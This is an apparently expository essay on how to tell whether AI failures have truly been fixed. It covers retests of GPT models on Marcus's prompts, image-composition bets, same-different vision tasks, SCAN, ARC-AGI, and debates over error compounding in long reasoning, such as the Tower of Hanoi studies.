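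This test sometimes finds only part of an ability. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) looked for the internal signal that leads a reasoning model to backtrack and correct itself. The base model had a very similar signal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Strengthening this signal made the reasoning model backtrack more but had no such effect on the base model. So training apparently taught the model to backtrack using a representation it already had.

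## Failures that disappeared, and whether their cause did too

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which fix they applied. More often, a company releases a new model that no longer fails on the old examples, and outsiders have to work out whether the cause has gone or only those failures have. They need to test the model on new examples, just as a teacher needs a new exam to find out whether pupils who got full marks on last year's published one learned the subject or just the answers.

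### Fifteen prompts

In June 2022 Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 prompts that Marcus had used to criticize earlier models. Nine of them dated from January 2020, when GPT-2 had failed them all. For example, GPT-2 gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and Creole as the language that someone from Mykonos would speak fluently. The newer model answered three and Greek. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that it got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one graded doubtful answers, such as the one to the Trenton prompt.

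The other six came from Marcus and Davis's 2020 list of GPT-3's failures. In one, someone with a cold drinks cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of grape juice. The original GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The newer version had the person take a sip to see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. Alexander gave the newer version 4.5 out of six. It got the half mark on a prompt about a lawyer with stained suit trousers, where it still had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court but added that this wouldn't normally be appropriate.

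Alexander concluded that Marcus's examples didn't reveal any special ability that the models lacked, because each new model corrected most of the previous one's mistakes. He added that Marcus might still be right that they lacked such an ability.

Marcus replied that the chance of a right answer had gone up but there had been "zero qualitative change". Davis had rerun all the questions from his and Marcus's 2020 article and found a more modest improvement. Some answers had gotten worse, which Alexander's retest couldn't reveal because it covered only old failures. Marcus also pointed out that OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have added the published examples to it.

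Alexander had tried to rule this out by testing a similar example alongside each prompt. He reported no sign of cheating, but he didn't publish the extra examples. Training on Marcus's articles would probably not have helped the model much, because they mostly paired the prompts with wrong answers, but training on corrected answers could have.

The comparison in Alexander's post "AI Size Solves Flubs" may not have tested size. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, whose largest version had 175 billion weights, as many as the original GPT-3. If he was right, the improvement between those two models came from further training.

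In 2023 someone gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts, plus reworded versions of a couple of them, and it answered every one correctly. This is good evidence of progress, but 15 questions are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model with an 82% chance of answering each question correctly would still get all 15 right about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). We also can't tell what fixed the failures, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training data.

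Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, but Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Alexander had also put the 15 questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is weak evidence, but we wouldn't usually take such a score to mean that a child has no model of the world.

### The bet on images

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet Alexander made about image generators. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. When the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought that fixing this would require a real internal model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 some generator would succeed on at least three of five such prompts. To succeed on a prompt, the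 generator had to get every detail right in at least one of ten images.

DALL-E 2 had succeeded on none of the five prompts. Three months later, Alexander counted three successes for Google's Imagen and declared victory, but professional graders counted only one. They counted two for DALL-E 3 in January 2024. That December, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported four successes for Imagen 3, while Alexander would have given it three. In June 2025, GPT-4o succeeded on all five prompts on the first try, and the judge confirmed that Alexander had won.

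The bet's terms were generous to the image generators. A generator that gets a scene right only 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of producing at least one correct image in ten. It would then have about a 99% chance of winning the bet by succeeding on three or more of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better than the bet required, but we couldn't have learned that from the bet's outcome.

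The bet also didn't specify what the fix would be. DALL-E 2 starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, whereas OpenAI describes GPT-4o's generator as part of the language model, producing an image piece by piece. The design, the training data and probably the size all changed, so someone who blamed DALL-E 2's architecture could have lost the bet and still been right about the cause.

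In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered combining parts. Developers can train a model on published prompts, so he tried new ones. One described five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Its first attempt gave the one-armed person two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle a wheel.

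These failures may not have the same cause as the misplaced lipstick. The stage prompt has more parts than the prompts in the bet, and several of those parts contradict what pictures usually show, so a generator could get them wrong because it tends to produce probable images. Marcus also tried a new prompt closer to the old ones, in which a scientist at a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. This suggests that the improvement went beyond the published prompts, at least for scenes of similar difficulty. But Alexander also found that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

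Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a pelican rides a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. A horse riding an astronaut was one of Marcus's examples from 2022. The new picture is impressive, although it wrongly gives the astronaut prehensile toes. But one picture that somebody chose to post can't show how often the generator succeeds.

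### Same or different

The cause of a failure is easier to find in small image networks, because researchers can retrain them and change one thing at a time. Firestone's example of a failure that probably reflected missing competence was judging whether things are the same or different. None of his three rules for a fair comparison seemed to excuse the failure. Giving the networks human limits wouldn't help them, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and nobody had tailored the pictures to people. Even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. He compared the networks to Nim, although he allowed that another test might still reveal the ability.

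In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine small convolutional networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on 23 problems that involved simple closed curves. The networks did well on many problems about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes was in the middle. They did worse on problems about sameness, and stayed close to chance on some of these.

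Firestone's most striking figure applies to only one problem, in which one shape had to be the mirror image of the other. A million examples weren't enough for the best network to learn it, while people needed about six. Larger networks did better on the sameness problems, an early hint that size mattered.

In a second experiment, Ricci and colleagues used the same pictures for two tasks. Each picture usually contained two small patterns of black and white squares. In the first task, the network had to judge whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and it always learned this quickly. In the second, it had to judge whether the patterns matched. When the pictures were larger, more than half of the training runs on this task never got above chance in 20 million images. Ricci and colleagues suggested that the network was learning a separate template for each pair of positions,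 with each template subtracting one part of the picture from another. A larger picture has many more pairs of positions, so the network would need far more templates.

This was a good architectural argument because it gave a mechanism and explained where the failures began. But Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, to high accuracy on all 23 problems, including the one with mirror images, using only 28,000 pictures. They had changed both the depth and the training, since their network had already learned to classify photographs. When trained on 1,000 pictures, it still did worse on problems about sameness than on those about position. Funke and colleagues thought it unfair to compare this result with people's, because people have a lifetime of visual experience.

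The new network's test pictures were also of the same kind as its training pictures. In 2022, Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers tested such networks on new kinds of shapes, and accuracy fell sharply. Close variants of the original failure therefore remained after it had disappeared.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a combination of model and training that handled most variants of the same-different task. Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance on squiggly outlines. The researchers then tried a vision transformer that had already learned to match 400 million images with their captions. After training on 6,400 pictures of squiggles, it got 97.7% right on handwritten characters, 99.1% on colored shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects. It also got 80% to 90% right on realistic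 scenes in which two copies of an object could differ in angle and lighting.

One of the five training runs did much worse, however, and the results depended heavily on the training images. After training on photographs instead of squiggles, the same kind of network got every photograph right but scored 50% on squiggles, the score expected from guessing. It had probably learned to compare colors and textures, which the squiggles lack. Tartaglini and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the overall success, including the number of images, captions with words like "same", and attention, which can compare distant parts of a picture in the first layer.

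The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. They went back to the small networks from the original experiments and changed only the training algorithm. Each task t used a different kind of shape and had its own penalty Lₜ. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that minimize

L₁(φ) + L₂(φ) + L₃(φ) + …

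The alternative, called meta-learning, looks for starting weights θ that work well after a little practice on each task. If a practice step changes θ to φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ), where α is the step size, it minimizes

L₁(φ₁) + L₂(φ₂) + L₃(φ₃) + …

The network learns from a few labeled pictures, and the algorithm then scores it on others. A rule that works only for the first pictures scores poorly, so training favors more general rules.

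With ordinary training, the networks averaged about 50% accuracy across ten kinds of shape. With meta-learning on the same pictures, the network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect. When Gupta and colleagues left each kind of shape out of training in turn and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds. Accuracy was lower for the other three but still above chance, even on the worst, where much deeper networks had failed in Puebla and Bowers's study.

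For these shapes, the original failure was a learning barrier rather than an architectural limit. But the format gives a network up to ten labeled pictures before each test, which probably made new shapes easier. Gupta and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the pictures, so networks may still have trouble with larger ones.

Strong models still failed at harder comparisons in 2025. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini did no better than weaker models at comparing objects that appeared as connected wholes, although they improved by 12 to 17% on two other versions of the task. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) found that models often failed to match pictures by a shared relation, such as matching a pair of identical cups with a pair of identical shoes. They also found that an early mechanism inside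 the models grouped pictures by the objects they contained, while a later one grouped them by relation. If the first often overrides the second, some of these failures are due to interference rather than a missing ability.

### Recombining known commands

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a test called SCAN to see whether networks had the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about. A network had to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. Recurrent networks trained on a random sample of the commands got up to 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" by itself, along with many combinations of the other commands. The best network got only 1.2% of combinations such as "jump twice" right, although a person who knows "walk twice" would find them trivial.

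The networks also did badly when the correct answer was longer than any in training, with a best score of about 21%. These two failures had different histories.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni themselves fixed the first failure, the inability to combine known words in new ways. They used meta-learning to train a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so that it had to work out each word from a few examples and then combine it with others. Its error rate on new combinations was below 1%, while a transformer trained in the usual way failed. But practice at recombining words did not fix the second failure, and the meta-trained transformer still got every answer wrong when it had to be longer than those in training.

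Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already solved the length test in 2022 without any further training. They gave 14 worked examples to a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. The examples showed it how to split a command into shorter ones and translate them in order. The model scored 99.7%, compared with about 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. SCAN had been online for years, so the model might have seen the answers, but memorized answers should have helped with either kind of prompt. The gain must have come mostly from the method in the examples, so the researchers supplied much of what the test was meant to measure.

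No single fix explains the progress on SCAN, and models that succeed on its short commands may still fail at other tasks, such as combining separate math skills.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Published tests like SCAN lose value as answers spread. ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, has public puzzles for practice, but its official scores come from private ones. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

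GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2024. That December, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, which helped it learn the format but couldn't have given it the answers to the hidden test puzzles.

In March 2025 ARC Prize released a second version with harder puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3, though OpenAI had changed the model by then. Whatever produced the high scores on the first version did not work well on the second. By December ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the best competition entry scored 24%. A year later, the winning competition entry scored 91.25% on the second version's private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,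 2026). Competition entries run offline, so no company could have collected those tasks in earlier tests.

The drop to 3% doesn't measure how much o3 had failed to generalize, because ARC Prize had designed the second version to be difficult for existing systems. It may have been harder for people too. Between two and ten people attempted each task and at least two solved it, but we can't infer from this how an average person would score.

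The third version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and puts a system into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The best models scored under 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, from about June, reported a leading score of only 1.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

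Both harnesses ran the same network. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI announced Astra with the higher score. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

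The shortfall of about 30 points therefore comes mostly from a lack of memory between requests, which a developer can supply. The rise from 1.5% to 62.7% needs another explanation, because both scores came from ARC Prize's standard testing. ARC Prize had rewritten its prompt around June to invite models to carry notes forward, which may have helped a little but can hardly explain a 61-point rise. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether the rest came from a new component, more training on similar games or something else.

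Keeping the puzzles hidden prevents a developer from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar puzzles. High scores on all three versions are good evidence that current systems can learn unfamiliar rules in small grid worlds, but weaker evidence about tasks that look nothing like these puzzles. Failures can also be misleading about reasoning ability. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) argues that models which receive such puzzles as pictures fail more often because they misread the picture than because they reason badly.

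### What a fair retest needs

To find out whether a cause has gone, we need to test the old and new models on both the published questions and new ones of the same kind. Here are some invented scores:

| | Published questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 30% |
| New model, if training fixed only the published questions | 90% | 35% |
| New model, if training removed the cause | 90% | 88% |

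We can then calculate how much of the improvement carries over:

share carried over = (gain on new questions) / (gain on published questions)

This is 5/60, or about 8%, in the second row and 58/60, or about 97%, in the third. We need the old model's scores to check whether the new questions are equally hard. Without them, we can't tell whether GPT-4o failed Marcus's stage prompt because it had learned only the published prompts or because the stage prompt was harder.

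The published set has to include questions that the old model got right, for Davis's reason. The old model should also answer everything again, since some of its original failures may have been bad luck. For the new questions, researchers should settle on a recipe before they see any answers, and report every attempt. Someone who tries 100 prompts on a model that is right 98% of the time has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. Marcus found half a dozen in under an hour, but without knowing how many prompts he tried, we can't turn that into a failure rate. (He and Davis did publish all their attempts in their earlier tests of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2.)

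Grading needs rules too, as the argument over Imagen showed. Graders should have written criteria and shouldn't know which model produced an answer. They should report how often a single attempt succeeds, even if they also count the best of ten. Both models should run with the same harness and the same amount of computation, or a change in either will be mistaken for a change in the network. Testing people on the new questions also helps, because failing a variant that most people get wrong doesn't show that a model lacks an ordinary human ability.

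A retest that meets all these conditions can show that a failure has disappeared, including on similar questions. Learning why requires changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, as Gupta and colleagues did when they trained the same networks on the same pictures with a different algorithm. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4 or Astra, but OpenAI could train smaller versions with and without each change, test them on the old failures, and publish the results.

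## Long calculations and multi-step reasoning

A model can pass a retest on new questions and still fail when the questions get longer. Multiplying eight-digit numbers takes the same kinds of steps as multiplying two-digit numbers, so a person who can do one can usually do the other, given time and paper. Models have often solved only the shorter problems. Some critics think this was bound to happen, because even a small chance of error at each step makes a mistake likely somewhere in a long answer.

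### The argument that errors multiply

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun added on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In September 2025 he was still calling auto-regressive LLMs "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

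If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 steps is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 tries. If the model catches and corrects 99% of its errors as it makes them, the error rate falls to 0.0001 per step, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to 90%. Accuracy still decays exponentially, but it takes 100 times as many steps to fall by the same amount.

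The decay stops if the language model can also go back and fix old errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model, in which the language model is either on track or off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and gets back on track with probability c, then in the long run it is on track with probability c/(c + e). The last row of this table assumes c = 0.5.

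| Error rate of 0.01 per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error corrected | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 99% of errors corrected at once | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Half of remaining errors corrected at each later step | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Whether an error is permanent depends partly on what counts as the answer. If a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, then corrects it to 408, its final answer is right despite the error. A comment on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made this point about written reasoning. LeCun's e should therefore include only the errors that a model never fixes, and we can't estimate that rate from how often the model makes errors. Some theorists still assume that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes that adding tokens to two different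 outputs never brings them closer together. That seems reasonable for a finished text that nobody can edit, but not for rough work.

LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Suppose a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet it will solve about 90% of long problems, however long they are. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors within an answer are similarly concentrated at a few key tokens. If so, the chance of success depends on the number of key tokens rather than the total length, but it will still fall exponentially if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length.

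A proof in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much long-run success depends on correcting mistakes. It covers tasks that repeat the same operation, and it allows for some chance of recovering from a mistake. The upper limit on long-run success is the same expression, c/(c + e), but Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than e, because they took recovery to mean reaching the right result by luck from a wrong input. If c is 0.0001 and e is 0.01, the limit is about 1%, compared with 98% when c is 0.5. A model that can check its work doesn't have to rely on luck. Dziri and colleagues also note that their results apply to anything that estimates the steps well but imperfectly, which would include a careful clerk, so the proof doesn't identify a limit specific to transformers.

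### Multiplication

Dziri and colleagues also tested models on multiplication. Without fine-tuning, ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59%. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written-out calculations. They extended one training run to 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether a general method would eventually appear, but none did.

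The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from training. The models learned shortcuts such as working out the last digit of a product from only the last digits of the two numbers. When GPT-3 correctly multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't trained on, its written steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time, so it can't have been getting all those answers from the steps.

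Dziri and colleagues described the problem as a fundamental challenge that written steps can't solve. But they also said that transformers can express all the tasks they tested, so the question is why training doesn't find the solution.

The arithmetic itself suggests an answer. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. Long multiplication then computes a running sum for each place:

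sₖ = a₀bₖ + a₁bₖ₋₁ + … + aₖb₀ + carry from the previous place

We write the last digit of sₖ in the answer and carry the rest. For 23 × 47, the first sum is 3 × 7 = 21, so we write 1 and carry 2. The next is 3 × 4 + 2 × 7 + 2 = 28, so we write 8 and carry 2. The last is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, which gives 1,081. With two four-digit numbers, a middle digit can depend on four products and on a carry that depends on several more, so it is much harder to compute than the digits at the ends.

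In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues taught a small model to multiply large numbers without writing out the intermediate steps. They first trained GPT-2 Small to write all the steps, then gradually deleted them from the training examples, starting with the earliest, until only the answer was left. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

In 2025, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues compared the internal workings of a model trained this way with those of one trained on answers alone. The answer-only model got less than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right. The successful model computed products of pairs of digits, stored them at earlier positions and retrieved them when needed. The answer-only model had learned the digits at the ends, but its training had stalled on the middle ones at a point where small changes to the weights didn't help. When Bai's team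 added a second training objective, predicting the running sum, the same architecture reached 99% accuracy without any written steps.

Multiplying numbers of these sizes without writing out the steps is therefore a learning barrier for transformers of this kind. Both fixes gave the model information about the intermediate results, so they probably added an ability instead of revealing one. Neither fix solves the other problem that Dziri and colleagues found, since a model that has learned to multiply nine-digit numbers may still fail at twelve digits.

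### The Illusion of Thinking

Reasoning models write out their steps, so they don't have to multiply in their heads. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that these models also break down on long problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose length they could control:

- Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and a larger disk can never rest on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
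- Checker Jumping. Two rows of checkers have to change places by sliding and jumping forward.
- River Crossing. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- Blocks World. Stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for the puzzle didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models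 lack reasoning abilities that generalize.

The word "collapse" may exaggerate what happened on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a model got each move wrong with a constant probability of 0.67%, it would solve 81% of puzzles with five disks, 43% with seven, 18% with eight and 3% with nine. A steady error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate wasn't steady, since it got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

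Solution length also can't explain why Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. That would be a gap in the training data, which is hard to reconcile with their references to fundamental limits.

### Which replies hold

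The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that it was a joke full of errors. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus treated this as settling the matter, but at least one of the reply's objections was right.

Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing these impossible puzzles, which they later dropped. They replied that the models had already failed with three pairs.

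Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of River Crossing. It easily solved those with a two-seat boat, the size on which the earlier models had failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. These take up to 200 moves but are easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time without separating anyone from their agent. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. The original River Crossing results were therefore partly a fault of the test, but some real difficulty remained.

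Lawsen's objection about output limits holds only for the largest towers. At about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the models could write at most 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The final list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the output limit can't explain failures there.

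Lawsen suggested that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This surely happens sometimes, but when models failed with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, and stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move before the stop. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the idea more directly by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the pair did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

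Lawsen also reported that models did very well with 15 disks when he asked for a program that prints the solution. He ran too few trials to give reliable figures, but the result is believable because the program is short and well known. It shows that the models can write down the method, but not that they can carry it out for 32,767 moves, which is closer to what Shojaee and colleagues were testing.

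Some of Shojaee and colleagues' answers to critics don't hold up either. Some critics blamed the errors on the random choice of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token and found that it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. That rules out randomness as the main cause, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes that accumulate. Critics also said that giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi adds nothing, because the model already knows it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that an algorithm didn't help with the less familiar Checker Jumping either. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was to try possible moves and back up when stuck, so the model still had to do the search.

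### Following a plan for many steps

If a model has the right method and still fails, the problem is execution. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving models the plan and all the information they needed. The models only had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total for as many steps as possible.

Sinha's team pointed out that the multiplication of errors also has an encouraging side. If each step fails independently with probability e, the length at which a model succeeds half the time is

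n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises this length from about 69 steps to about 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises accuracy only from 99% to 99.9%.

In their experiments, larger models completed longer tasks than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on single steps. But errors weren't independent, because models made more mistakes when the text so far contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this. Here the dependence made long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies. Reasoning models mostly avoided the problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one response.

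Two papers from 2026 examine where the errors come from. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, including multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi. LeCun's kind of formula fitted the results poorly. They propose instead that attention picks up a little irrelevant information from each token, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. When q is 2, it simplifies to

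accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accuracy under Raju and Netrapalli's formula therefore stays high for longer and then drops faster, much like the reported collapse.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers gave the models a rule that determines which disk to move at each step, and labeled the disks in random order so that memorized solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy still fell along the curve as length increased. They take this as evidence that small errors accumulate, not that reasoning fails.

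The formula fits well in most cases, but a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit well even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. When the researchers made the model follow one method, the formula worked. Better evidence for their explanation comes from a fix based on it. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit is labeled with its place. With these labels to guide attention, Flash multiplied better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

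Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, examined the internal workings of four small open models while adding reasoning steps to seven kinds of problem. The errors were concentrated at certain points. In a parity problem told as a story with 50 actions, 78.6% of them came from recalling the wrong person's name. At these points the network often contained signals for both the right token and the wrong one, and a few attention heads strengthened the wrong one. Switching off a single head often restored the right answer.

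This is interference of the kind that Millière and Rathkopf describe, in which one mechanism hides the work of another. Li and colleagues built a method that decides which head to switch off and when, and it raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights by an average of 6.8 percentage points. When they gave the method the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%, which still left nearly 40% of the answers wrong. Interference therefore seems to explain some of these failures but not all.

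### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without making an error. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that models must fail at long tasks. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a language model that was small and cheap even then.

Their system asked for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, so the model never had to read a long history of its own work. The system repeated each request until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number of votes. If each vote is independently right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the chance that the wrong answer gets ahead by k votes first is

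(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets 0.2% of moves wrong. Without voting, its chance of getting a million moves in a row right is practically zero. If an answer has to lead by three votes to be accepted, the error rate per move falls to about 8 in a billion, and that chance rises to about 99%.

Voting removes the assumption that errors are permanent, but it works only if errors are fairly independent. If the model usually gave the same wrong move at some position, more votes would make that move more likely to win. Meyerson's team also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

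Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the puzzle into parts, and it didn't help much. But they supplied no strategy and no way to catch errors, so one bad move still ruined the whole attempt. In the interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun called generating many candidates and picking the best "incredibly wasteful". That may be true, but it is an objection about efficiency, and his formula was supposed to show that long answers can't be reliable.

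None of these experiments tested the strongest models of December 2026, so we can't assume that those models also fail at eight disks. The most recent results are mixed. GPT-5 could keep a running total for over 1,000 steps, but it still failed at binary addition at lengths up to 128, even when Altabaa and colleagues let it reason. Newer systems have carried out long sequences of actions in unfamiliar games, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, though with a harness that helped it remember. We would need to test current models on new puzzles, with and without tools, to find out how far they can get unaided.

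### Does success with tools count?

Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models use tools. They compare this to a math exam in which students have to integrate by hand instead of using software, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the students understand. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, objected that even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and internet access, and asked why we should judge the language model without them.

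Both views are reasonable because they concern different systems. Whether a success counts as the model's own also depends on what the help does. When a model checks its work in its chain of thought, it gets only time and room to write, so the success is its own, just as a person's long multiplication on paper is theirs. A model that writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi shows that it knows the method, but the computer makes the moves. An outside checker, such as software that rejects invalid proofs, can alert a model to errors it would have missed. The model may then deserve credit for finding the answer, but the reliability belongs to the model and checker together.

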